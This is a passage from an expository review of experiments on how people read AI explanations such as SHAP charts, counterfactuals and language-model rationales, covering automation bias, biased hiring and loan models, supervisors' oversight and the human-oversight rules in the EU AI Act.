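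The study does support the point about attention. Participants shown feature importance were more likely to say they had no strong intuition about the answer. One complained that the coloured words made them "think less", and another scanned the colours instead of reading the biography. Feature importance did not make people more accurate than they had been alone, and it led them to follow wrong predictions. People shown similar cases followed fewer wrong predictions and did better than either they or the AI did alone.

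The participants were unusual, since 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning, and talking through every decision may have made them more careful. The study also had no condition in which people saw the prediction without an explanation, so it shows how beliefs affect the use of explanations but can't show whether explanations amplify a bias.

### A bias that grows without explanations

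A model's output can shift people's judgement even without an explanation. Von Felten and colleagues studied base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. In their breast cancer screening example, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but many people, including doctors, guess far higher.

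In the experiment, 46 people in the UK decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions said that colds are very common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Participants gave a first diagnosis from a list of symptoms, saw an AI tool's advice without an explanation, and could then change their answer. Each participant diagnosed 60 patients with a tool trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and 60 with a tool trained on about 90% dengue cases. Both tools gave the right advice for half of the patients.

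Advice from the dengue-heavy tool doubled the odds that people chose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced tool (p < .001). As people worked through the patients with the dengue-heavy tool, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice, whereas with the balanced tool they chose it less often over time. People shifted towards dengue even though they resisted most of the dengue-heavy tool's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the tool was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced tool.

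It is less clear that the tool amplified a bias people already had. Before any advice, participants chose dengue about 0.63 times as often as a cold. Von Felten and colleagues count this as taking the base rates into account. If they are right, the tool created the neglect of dengue's rarity instead of strengthening it. But the instructions had mentioned only six locally acquired cases in Europe, so 0.63 seems far too high for people who had fully absorbed that information.

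For research on explanations, the experiment mainly shows why studies need a group that sees only the output, because the advice alone was enough to change people's diagnoses.

### First impressions of the model

Readers also form beliefs about the model itself. An officer who sees it make several mistakes in the first week may distrust its later explanations, and a supervisor who first sees it in a week when it performs well may trust them too much. Psychologists call this a primacy effect, a type of order effect in which early information counts for more than it should.

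Earlier studies conflicted. Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw a model do well at first relied on it too much, and those who saw early errors underestimated it. Honeycutt and colleagues had found no order effect on trust in 2020. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, ran two larger experiments, with 713 people in total. The explanation was a box on a blurred photograph, which supposedly marked the region where a model had detected a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. (The researchers had made up the model and placed the boxes themselves.)

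In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 images, and the model's box was right in 60% of them. For one group, the model seemed to improve from 40% correct in the first half to 80% in the second. For another, it declined from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. Order made no detectable difference to how much people said they trusted the model (p = .909). It had a clear effect only when the model's box was wrong on a difficult image. In those cases, the boxes of people who had seen many early errors overlapped the model's by an average of 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

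The second experiment had two sessions, and participants believed the model had been updated in between. Its accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, but the second session was the same for everyone. In that session, the groups no longer differed detectably in how much they agreed with the model or trusted it. Their accuracy on wrong boxes differed slightly, which Pesenti and colleagues think may be noise.

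These results count against the idea that people cling to any belief once they have formed it. With well over a hundred people in most groups, the experiments were large enough to detect fairly small effects. But participants had formed their beliefs only minutes earlier, and they could see for themselves in each photograph whether the box enclosed a face. The employment counsellors had worked with jobseekers for years, and the service never told them whether their ratings had been right, so a counsellor who was wrong about graduates could have read hundreds of explanations without finding out.

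## Whether explanations make people follow or resist a biased model

People bring their own beliefs to a case, and the model they consult can also be biased, for instance by scoring women lower than equally qualified men. An explanation might expose that bias and lead people to resist the model. It might also make a biased recommendation easier to follow by giving a reason that seems legitimate.

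Whether people follow or resist a biased model depends heavily on which feature the explanation mentions. Suppose the college's formula also subtracted 0.03 from every woman's score. A woman with an SAT of 1240 and a GPA of 3.4 would get 0.465 + 0.34 − 0.03 = 0.775, and the college would reject her. She would have got in with an SAT of 1310, with a GPA of 3.65, or as a man with the same SAT and GPA (0.805). All three counterfactuals are correct, but an officer would learn that the college discriminates only from the last. A SHAP chart would always list her sex, with a contribution of −0.015 if half the applicants are women. If the model relied on a stand-in for sex, such as attendance at a girls' school, neither type of explanation would mention sex.

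### Sixty hiring decisions

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested what happens when a model bases its decisions on gender but its explanations never mention gender. Participants played a hiring manager and chose between two candidates 60 times. Each candidate had scores from 2 to 10 for experience, references, soft skills and education, and an AI-generated photograph that was the only sign of gender. The researchers paired photographs with scores at random, so neither gender was better qualified on average.

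Participants made the first 20 decisions alone, the next 20 with recommendations from an AI assistant, and the last 20 alone. In each block, 14 of the decisions were between a man and a woman. For two of the four groups, the assistant always recommended the man in these decisions, and for the other two it always recommended the woman. Within each of these two conditions, one group saw only the recommendation, and the other also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been higher.

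That explanation was false. The assistant was a simple rule that used only gender in mixed pairs, so no education score could have changed its recommendation. The program found a feature on which the losing candidate scored lower and presented it as the reason. The correct counterfactual was that the assistant would have recommended her if she had been a man. Kuhl and Bush chose this set-up to control exactly what people saw, but it means they tested a plausible but false explanation. Software that checks its counterfactuals against the model wouldn't show a false one, though it could show a true one that leaves gender out, as in the college example.

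The researchers recruited 363 people online and kept 294 after quality checks. When the candidates were about equally qualified, people followed the assistant 70% of the time, whereas someone who ignored it would have agreed with it about half the time. The counterfactuals had no detectable effect on how often people followed the assistant (p = .123), how much they said they trusted it (p = .382) or how confident they were in their decisions (p = .109).

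At the end, only eight of the 294 participants reported any systematic bias. More may have noticed it, because the question was optional and asked only whether they had noticed anything about the tool. But 51 people offered theories about how the assistant worked, such as that it cared most about education or preferred the candidate on the left, and missed the bias that had decided every mixed pair. Kuhl and Bush don't report how many of the eight had seen counterfactuals, so we can't tell whether the counterfactuals made the bias harder to spot.

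### After the assistant was gone

The researchers then compared each person's last 20 decisions with the first 20, using only mixed pairs in which both candidates had the same total score. People who had seen recommendations without explanations leaned more towards the gender that the assistant had favoured. Vicente and Matute had already found in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) that people can take on a bias in this way. People who had seen counterfactuals moved in the opposite direction, choosing women more often than before if the assistant had favoured men, and men more often if it had favoured women. The effect of the assistant's bias depended on whether people had seen explanations (p = .003).

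Kuhl and Bush suggest that the counterfactuals triggered reactance, or pushing back against perceived pressure. In their account, people sensed the bias but couldn't describe it, and then overcompensated. The counterfactuals may instead have made people repeatedly imagine the losing candidate with a better score, so that candidates of that gender came to seem nearly good enough. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

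Kuhl and Bush also doubt whether the reversal made people fairer. Over many equal pairs, an unbiased person would choose men about half the time. The published measure treats a drop from 60% to 50%, which corrects a bias, the same as a drop from 50% to 40%, which creates one.

Comparing the two groups that saw counterfactuals is more informative. They presumably started with similar preferences, but one moved towards men and the other towards women. Wherever they started, at least one group must have moved away from an even split, so the reversal, if real, introduced a new distortion in at least one of them. It also came too late to help anyone the assistant had treated unfairly, because people who saw counterfactuals followed the assistant about as often as the others did while it was on the screen.

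There are good reasons to doubt that the reversal is real. Only 130 people had seen equal pairs both before and after, which left 31 to 37 in each group. The published spread of the scores implies that about one mixed pair in twelve was equal, so most people's shift probably rests on one or two choices in each block. Kuhl and Bush also don't report whether each group's shift differed from zero, so the counterfactuals may have cancelled the assistant's influence rather than reversed it. The experiment does still count against the worry that counterfactuals make people absorb more of a model's bias than they would from its recommendations alone.

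### Noticing that a loan model is unfair

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the explanations listed the applicant's sex, whereas nothing on the screen in the hiring experiment connected the recommendation to gender. The 818 participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning, looked at seven recommendations from a loan model that used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, the model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One of the seven cases showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and only one of them got the loan.

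The first part of the study compared six visual explanations. Four showed how much each feature contributed to the output, and one gave if-then rules. The sixth, ceteris paribus profiles, plotted how the output would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

People who understood the model better trusted it less (r = −0.28), which Kaufman and colleagues attribute to perceived bias. Each extra point on the comprehension test was associated with 0.27 points more perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias was associated with 2.35 points less trust. Through perceived bias, each point of comprehension was therefore associated with 0.63 points less trust. After accounting for perceived bias, they found no detectable link between comprehension and trust (p = .49).

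A correlation like this could arise because suspicious people read more carefully, so the researchers ran three further experiments:

| What the researchers changed | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit values to the profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Kept the biased model but made the display more complex | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

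The figures are in standard deviations. The first two rows are encouraging, because clearer explanations lowered trust in an unfair model and people trusted a fairer model more. The bottom row is worrying, because a designer can make people trust an unfair model more by cluttering the screen, even though they understand it about as well as before.

The ceteris paribus profiles were the study's closest equivalent to counterfactual explanations, because one plot showed what the model's output would have been for an applicant of the other sex. Yet people who saw these profiles perceived the least bias and trusted the model most, with an average trust score of 58.3, compared with 45.8 for one of the SHAP charts. That plot contained the evidence of discrimination, but readers had to find it among the plots for the other features. A sentence stating that the applicant would have got the loan as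 a man would be much harder to overlook, though Kaufman and colleagues did not test one.

Some participants may have reacted simply to seeing sex on the list. A few called even the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex and age. Participants who thought the model would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one, trusted it far more (by 1.26 standard deviations) and perceived less bias. This is only a correlation, but if it holds more widely, the people a biased model favours will be the least likely to notice the bias.

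The participants rated their trust in the model but made no loan decisions with it. Someone who calls a model unfair may still follow it when applicants are waiting. In the hiring experiment, groups that apparently made different choices later had shown no detectable difference in trust, so trust ratings predict behavior poorly.

### Switching to the model's wrong answer

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour by asking 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI system's classification and could then change their answer. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers tampered with the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time, and they never told participants how they were doing. The AI's errors did not disfavour any group of people.

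On average, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so consulting the AI made their answers worse. Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations affected the harmful switches in two opposing ways. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent (a standardised effect of 0.19). Finding it transparent was directly linked to fewer harmful switches (−0.26), but also to more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, both of which were linked to more harmful switches (0.43 in total). Overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches (0.17).

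The paper concludes that explanations can strengthen automation bias, but its experiment is weak evidence for this. Seeing an explanation had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switching, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. Multiplying the effects along the paper's own chain from explanations to harmful switches gives 0.19 × 0.17, or about 0.03. The mechanism is still plausible, because a manager who has been given reasons may feel that the system has already justified the decision and check it less carefully.

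The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and they measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the last car. By then, someone who had often switched to the AI's answer had a reason to call it competent and hold it responsible. The paper treats harmful switches as the special problem because neither trust nor responsibility detectably predicted helpful ones. But people who found the AI more transparent made more switches of both kinds, and the two overall associations were almost identical (0.173 and 0.174), so these people may simply have been readier to take its advice.

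In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations also had no detectable effect on reliance. On a scale from 10 to 50, self-reported reliance averaged 33.9 among participants who saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, 33.4 among those who saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and 32.0 among those who saw no explanation (p = .40). Participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (p < .001), but explanations had no detectable effect on their confidence (p = .652).

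### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

A language model's explanation may read just as smoothly when its answer is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Danry and colleagues, who found that explanations designed to mislead can be more persuasive than accurate explanations or no explanation. The three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used explanations that were not designed to mislead, but some gave reasons for wrong answers.

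In the first experiment, 27 students tried to work out the missing panel in grids of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a few lines written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation (p = .010). The explanations seem to have reassured students without making them more accurate. However, nobody took a third look at a puzzle without an explanation, and the extra look may itself have made students more confident.

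The second experiment gave 100 students ten puzzles each. One group worked alone, and four groups of 20 saw an AI's answers, which were right for six puzzles and wrong for four. Cohen and colleagues counted a recovery when a student rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. The third experiment gave 80 students logical reasoning questions like those in the LSAT, with the same proportions of right and wrong AI answers.

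| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Shape puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT questions | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% |
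| LSAT questions | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |

In the top two rows, the group shown a fluent explanation had 13 recoveries out of 80, and the group shown a confidence figure had 30 out of 80. This is tentative evidence that errors are harder to notice with a fluent explanation than with a confidence figure. Across the four groups with AI help, the differences in recovery narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .055), and overall accuracy did not differ detectably.

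The comparison also has a problem that more participants wouldn't fix. The explanations came from Claude, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles. The researchers chose each system's puzzles separately so that both got six right and four wrong. The two groups therefore had to recover from different errors on different puzzles, and Claude's errors may have been harder to catch.

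On the LSAT questions, students were most accurate and corrected the most AI errors when they saw the language model's explanations. They answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer (p < .001). The difference in error correction is less certain, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. Even with these explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

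Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons are easier to use for a verbal argument than for a pattern of shapes. The instructions to the models may also have mattered. The researchers asked Claude to explain its best answer, but asked ChatGPT-5, which supplied the LSAT explanations, for a sentence or two on every answer choice. A fair description of the other choices could help students notice that one of them was better. The probabilities also differed between the tasks, and people can use them to spot errors only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. DCNet often spread its probabilities over several answers, while ChatGPT-5 was often almost certain of wrong answers.

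### When reliance rises, falls or changes direction

The value of relying on a model depends on whether its output is right. The LSAT explanations raised students' agreement with the AI's right answers by 27 percentage points and their recovery from its wrong answers by 20, so they improved reliance in both cases. The counterfactuals in the stroke study made people reject more outputs, both right and wrong, which helped mainly because the model was usually wrong.

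Explanations seem most likely to help people rely on correct outputs and reject wrong ones when readers can check the explanations against the case. A student can reread an LSAT argument to see whether the stated reason holds, but a participant who sees that the car model weighted mileage heavily cannot tell whether it should have. The explanation then gives little more than a general impression that the system is competent. That impression would increase reliance on right and wrong outputs alike, though the experiments here have not shown a reliable increase.

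An explanation can lower trust in a biased model if it shows readers something they already consider unfair, such as a lower score for being a woman. It has to show this plainly, as the loan displays did when they gave explicit values. Whether people would then overrule the model remains untested. They may also reject sound recommendations just because a protected attribute appears on the screen. At the employment service, SHAP explanations made counsellors' decisions less accurate, most of all when the explanations listed a college degree among the main reasons.

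If an explanation omits the objectionable factor, checking it against a single case does little to reveal the bias. A hiring manager who read that candidate B needed a better education score could confirm that B's score was lower and find nothing wrong. The bias was visible only across the recommendations, where the model recommended the same gender in every mixed-gender pair. A supervisor who reviews many decisions is more likely to notice this than someone deciding one case at a time, provided the supervisor compares cases instead of approving each one on its stated reason.

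## Whether a supervisor corrects the decision-maker's reading

An admissions officer decides one application at a time, while the supervisor has to compare decisions across applications. Suppose an impressive recommendation letter leads one officer to admit an applicant who fell 20 SAT points short, while another officer rejects an applicant with the same shortfall and an equally good letter. Each decision is defensible alone, but the supervisor is supposed to notice that they are inconsistent. Neither applicant's counterfactual explanation would reveal the inconsistency.

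The supervisor also answers for other people's mistakes, and usually sees the file late, when it already contains a decision and a justification. The officer may have chosen which explanation to include. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists cherry-picking among the causes of bad explanations. In its example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan, but not that she would also have got it if she were a man. An officer can cherry-pick without meaning to deceive anyone, by putting in the file the explanation that best fits what he or she already believes, and the supervisor then uses that explanation to check the officer's reading.

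A supervisor may have to defend the college's decisions to parents as well as find the wrong ones. Martens and colleagues list justifying a decision and revealing faulty reasoning as separate purposes of an explanation, and an explanation can serve one without serving the other. For example, the explanation "thirty more SAT points" makes a rejection easy to defend whether or not the officer was right to follow the score.

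### Goals for one applicant and goals for the whole intake

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a strategic decision-maker, who chooses the algorithm and sets long-term goals, from a practical decision-maker, who sees the algorithm's recommendation in each case and makes the final decision. In the paper's running example, the leaders of an employment service want to reduce unemployment, and its counsellors decide who gets a training course. The college's supervisor is somewhere between the two, because they review individual files but are responsible for the whole intake.

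In the paper's framework, the strategist picks the algorithm A that maximises

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

Here g is the main objective, each ρ is a statistic about society, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each w is the weight the strategist gives to that statistic. The statistics all describe groups of people. A counsellor advising one jobseeker doesn't see these statistics and may not know the weights.

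If practical decision-makers can override the algorithm freely, the strategist has no control over the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that even when overrides are limited, a strategist who doesn't allow for them can choose the wrong algorithm. They also report that a limited number of overrides had a significant effect on a benchmark dataset.

For example, suppose the college admits 200 of 1,000 applicants and wants 60 of them (30%) to come from poorly funded districts. The model's recommendations would meet this target, but officers are allowed to override 5% of them, or 50. If they use the overrides to replace 25 applicants from poorly funded districts with 25 from better-funded ones, the share falls to 17.5%. Each of the 50 files could contain a correct counterfactual and a sensible reason for the override, so a supervisor would have to count admissions by district to notice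 the drop.

The officers in this example may have understood every explanation but not known about the 30% goal. A supervisor may therefore overrule an officer even when both have read the explanation correctly.

### How a second reader could help or fail

A supervisor may catch an officer's misreadings because the two hold different beliefs. For example, a supervisor who doubts that test scores mean much is unlikely to take "thirty more SAT points" as proof that the applicant lacks talent. But the supervisor may also repeat the officer's mistake, either because both saw the same misleading explanation or because the supervisor anchors on the officer's decision, starting from it and adjusting too little.

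Suppose an officer and a supervisor would each get 20 of every 100 decisions wrong. The table compares three ways their errors could combine.

| | Both right | Only officer wrong | Only supervisor wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| The same explanation misleads both | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Supervisor accepts half the decisions unchecked | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

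The middle row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, so the chance that both are wrong is 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. In the bottom row, the supervisor judges the other half of the cases independently.

In every row, the supervisor is wrong 20 times. A supervisor who simply has the last word would therefore leave the college with as many errors as it would have had with no supervisor at all, even if the two readers' beliefs were completely independent. The benefit comes from their disagreements, which show the college where to look again. If someone investigated every disagreement and always found the right answer, independent readers would leave only 4 errors, and the other pairs would leave 12. (A supervisor who is more accurate than the officer improves matters even without a further look, and a less accurate one makes them worse.)

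The bottom two rows are identical, so the college could not tell from these figures whether the explanation had misled both readers or the supervisor was deferring to the officer. An experiment could test this by hiding the officer's decision from some supervisors. If those supervisors still made the same mistakes as the officers, deference could not be the cause.

### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

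The loan study measured people's trust in an unfair model, so it didn't show whether people who can see that a model discriminates will overrule it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) measured people's decisions in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They call their participants overseers because each could override an AI's advice, but nobody reviewed the participants' own decisions.

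The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much of it to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict who would do well as an employee or a borrower. The "fair" systems used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" systems also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

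Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. The advice came with feature importance scores from LIME, an alternative to SHAP, shown as plus and minus signs. In one example, one applicant got two pluses for "male" and the other got two minuses for "female". The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

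Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The warning and the visible minus signs did not stop the AI from shifting people's choices towards men.

It did this even though participants often ignored its advice. When the AI graded one applicant two steps higher overall, people still chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. But a weak influence can add up when it always favors the same group. If an AI changed just 5 of 100 choices between a man and a woman, each time from the woman to the man, an even split would become 55 men and 45 women.

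Some participants may have accepted the discrimination to earn more money. The generic systems were more accurate because they used gender and nationality (91–92%, versus 84.5% for the fair ones), and most participants would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they had. The experiment can't separate this motive from automation bias.

Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices. Before choosing, they had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. People did override the fair AI to suit these preferences, as Gaudeul and colleagues conclude, but the preferences had as much influence on people who had the generic AI or no AI. The fair AI therefore didn't remove participants' biases, but it didn't make them worse either. This counts against one worry that had motivated the study,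 that prejudiced people could use an unbiased recommendation as a baseline and adjust it more precisely towards the applicants they prefer.

Every recommendation came with a feature-importance explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations made any difference, or whether a counterfactual that mentioned gender would have provoked more resistance.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants said their role was to represent their employer. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A supervisor could provide both, but one who also put the company first would have little reason to correct discrimination that seemed profitable.

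### Screeners and supervisors with one risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener takes reports of possible child abuse or neglect and recommends whether the county should investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Both see a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an AI system that predicts the risk that the county will remove the child from home within two years. If the score is 18 or above, the county investigates unless the supervisor goes through an override process. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of observations and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors there. The tool displayed no explanation, so the study shows how screeners and supervisors read the score but not how they would read a counterfactual.

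There was some support for the hopeful view, because screeners gave supervisors information the tool lacked. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the staff overrode the score. Screeners also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other and so raise the score. This information helps a supervisor correct the tool but not the screener, because a supervisor who hears about the family from the screener has no separate account to compare with it.

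The two people's judgements were also less independent than they looked. One screener said the tool had never changed their recommendations, but the researchers then watched the same screener switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score that wasn't high enough to make one mandatory. A supervisor who opened that file would see a high score and a worried screener, and could easily count them as two warnings even though the worry came from the score. This is the double counting described earlier, but it is harder to spot because the second warning comes from a colleague.

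Supervisors also didn't necessarily understand the tool better than screeners did. It had taken the type of allegation into account since 2018, but two supervisors and a screener were unsure of this or thought it made little difference. A supervisor who shares a screener's misunderstanding can't correct it. One supervisor worried that screeners might mistake a prediction about the next two years for a sign of immediate danger, but the screeners Kawakami and colleagues spoke to showed some awareness of the difference.

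Responsibility for the outcome did not always make supervisors more willing to challenge the score. Staff had heard that analysts held monthly meetings to discuss how often staff overrode mandatory investigations. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgement. One of them, apparently a supervisor, described helping screeners through such cases because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". All four supervisors used the score when they were unsure, and one recalled that a high score could turn an "iffy" case into a definite one.

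Supervisors also had to consider the caseworkers who would investigate. One decided not to investigate a family with a score of 13, partly to avoid adding to the caseworkers' workload. A screener could read the same file differently without misreading the score.

One screener felt that decisions had become more consistent since the tool was introduced, and that supervisors made fewer surprising ones. Providing consistency is part of a supervisor's job, but two people who rely on the same score will agree more often whether or not the score is right, so their agreement is weak evidence that either has read it well.

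Screeners and supervisors also made their own counterfactual explanations by running the tool with a family member left out, running it again with that person included, and comparing the two scores. Several, including a supervisor, wanted software that made these comparisons easier. This practice is much closer to what Yacoby and colleagues had hoped for than what the judges in their study did. The child-welfare staff were asking how the tool worked, and they chose the change themselves, so they were unlikely to mistake it for a new fact about the family.

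An earlier analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which Kawakami and colleagues discuss, found that staff reliably detected and overrode erroneous scores, so the process as a whole caught errors. The field study doesn't report how often supervisors reversed a screener, or whether the supervisor or the screener turned out to be right. It covered four supervisors in one office, so it is more useful for understanding how oversight can fail than for estimating how often it does.

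Neither study gave a decision-maker and a supervisor the same counterfactual explanation, and neither did the experiments with judges, employment counsellors or hiring participants. Each lacked a supervisor or a counterfactual explanation, so the evidence on whether supervisors correct a decision-maker's misreading is only indirect.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) examines pressures like those in Allegheny County, using the case of an algorithm that Polish employment offices used to profile jobseekers. Earlier research focused on the cognitive limits that make people rely too much on automated systems. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself also shape how well frontline staff oversee an algorithm. A supervisor usually works under the same policies and in the same organisation as the staff, so these pressures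 could lead both to make the same errors even if they think quite differently.

### Checking a system that is usually right

Some people supervise an AI system directly, with no human decision-maker in between. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people to check a language model's answers to hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew the model was right most of the time. They gave their own answer, questioned the model, and then answered again.

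Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time (p = .007), so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. However, they moved towards its answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. In a second experiment, people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias could explain this if they searched for evidence that supported the system's answers.

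The first experiment shows the disadvantage of a checker who has less information than the system. Supervisors at a college or a child-welfare office are often better placed to check, since they may have information about the case that the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study with better results and found that such knowledge probably contributed to them.

### What Article 14 requires

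The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables their overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of possible automation bias.

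The duty to enable correct interpretation could cover the misreadings of counterfactuals that researchers have observed. A display that led judges to believe a defendant's record had changed would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The provision on automation bias is weaker, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants knew that their AI might lead them to discriminate, but their choices still moved in its direction. The provision also covers only over-reliance on the system, so it doesn't apply to an overseer who rejects a fair recommendation out of prejudice.

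Article 14 doesn't generally require a second reader. An admissions officer who can override the college's model could be its only overseer. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this rule. Separate verification matters because, as the table of errors suggests, a colleague who merely countersigns would add little protection.

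None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for these uses, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

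Ben Green (2022) objects to relying on human oversight in this way because it lets government agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm algorithms do. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce empirical evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. A college held to that standard would have to show that its supervisors catch misread explanations, not just that they sign every file.

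## Changing what the explanation says

A college that relies on its supervisors to catch misread explanations could also try to make its explanations harder to misread. The smallest change is to add a note like Tešić and Hahn's, which warned people not to mistake a correlation for a cause. Other designs add information about the model, such as how widely a counterfactual applies, a range instead of a single value, or several counterfactuals instead of one. These additions are mostly meant to keep people from treating one case as a general rule.

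### What an applicant assumes

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank turns down her loan application and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply when she is 34.

Her plan assumes the counterfactual is stable, meaning that it still works if her other details change a little. By the time she reapplies, she will be two years older and earning more. She probably also assumes monotonicity, meaning that going further in the suggested direction can't hurt. If $14,000 is enough, $20,000 should be too.

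The paper also describes stability around the input, the assumption that the same change would work for similar applicants, such as other people in their early thirties with a similar salary and savings below $5,000. This assumption matters more to the bank's staff than to her.

Whether these assumptions hold depends on the model's decision boundary, the border between the cases it accepts and the cases it rejects. The college's formula has a straight boundary, and a higher SAT score never counts against an applicant. Models that learn complicated rules from data can have a jagged one. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict income from Californian census data, and the paper shows its boundary. In that example, someone who worked more hours than the counterfactual suggested would lose the favourable prediction.

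The same thing could happen at the college. Suppose it replaces its formula with a model trained on past students' results, and the model has learned that students whose test scores are much better than their grades often drop out. The model works like the old formula, except that it subtracts 0.04 from the score of anyone with an SAT of 1250 or more and a GPA below 3.5. The cut-off is still 0.80.

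| SAT | GPA | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 (the applicant) | 3.4 | 0.790 | Reject |
| 1230 (the counterfactual) | 3.4 | 0.801 | Admit |
| 1300 | 3.4 | 0.788 | Reject |
| 1340 | 3.4 | 0.803 | Admit |

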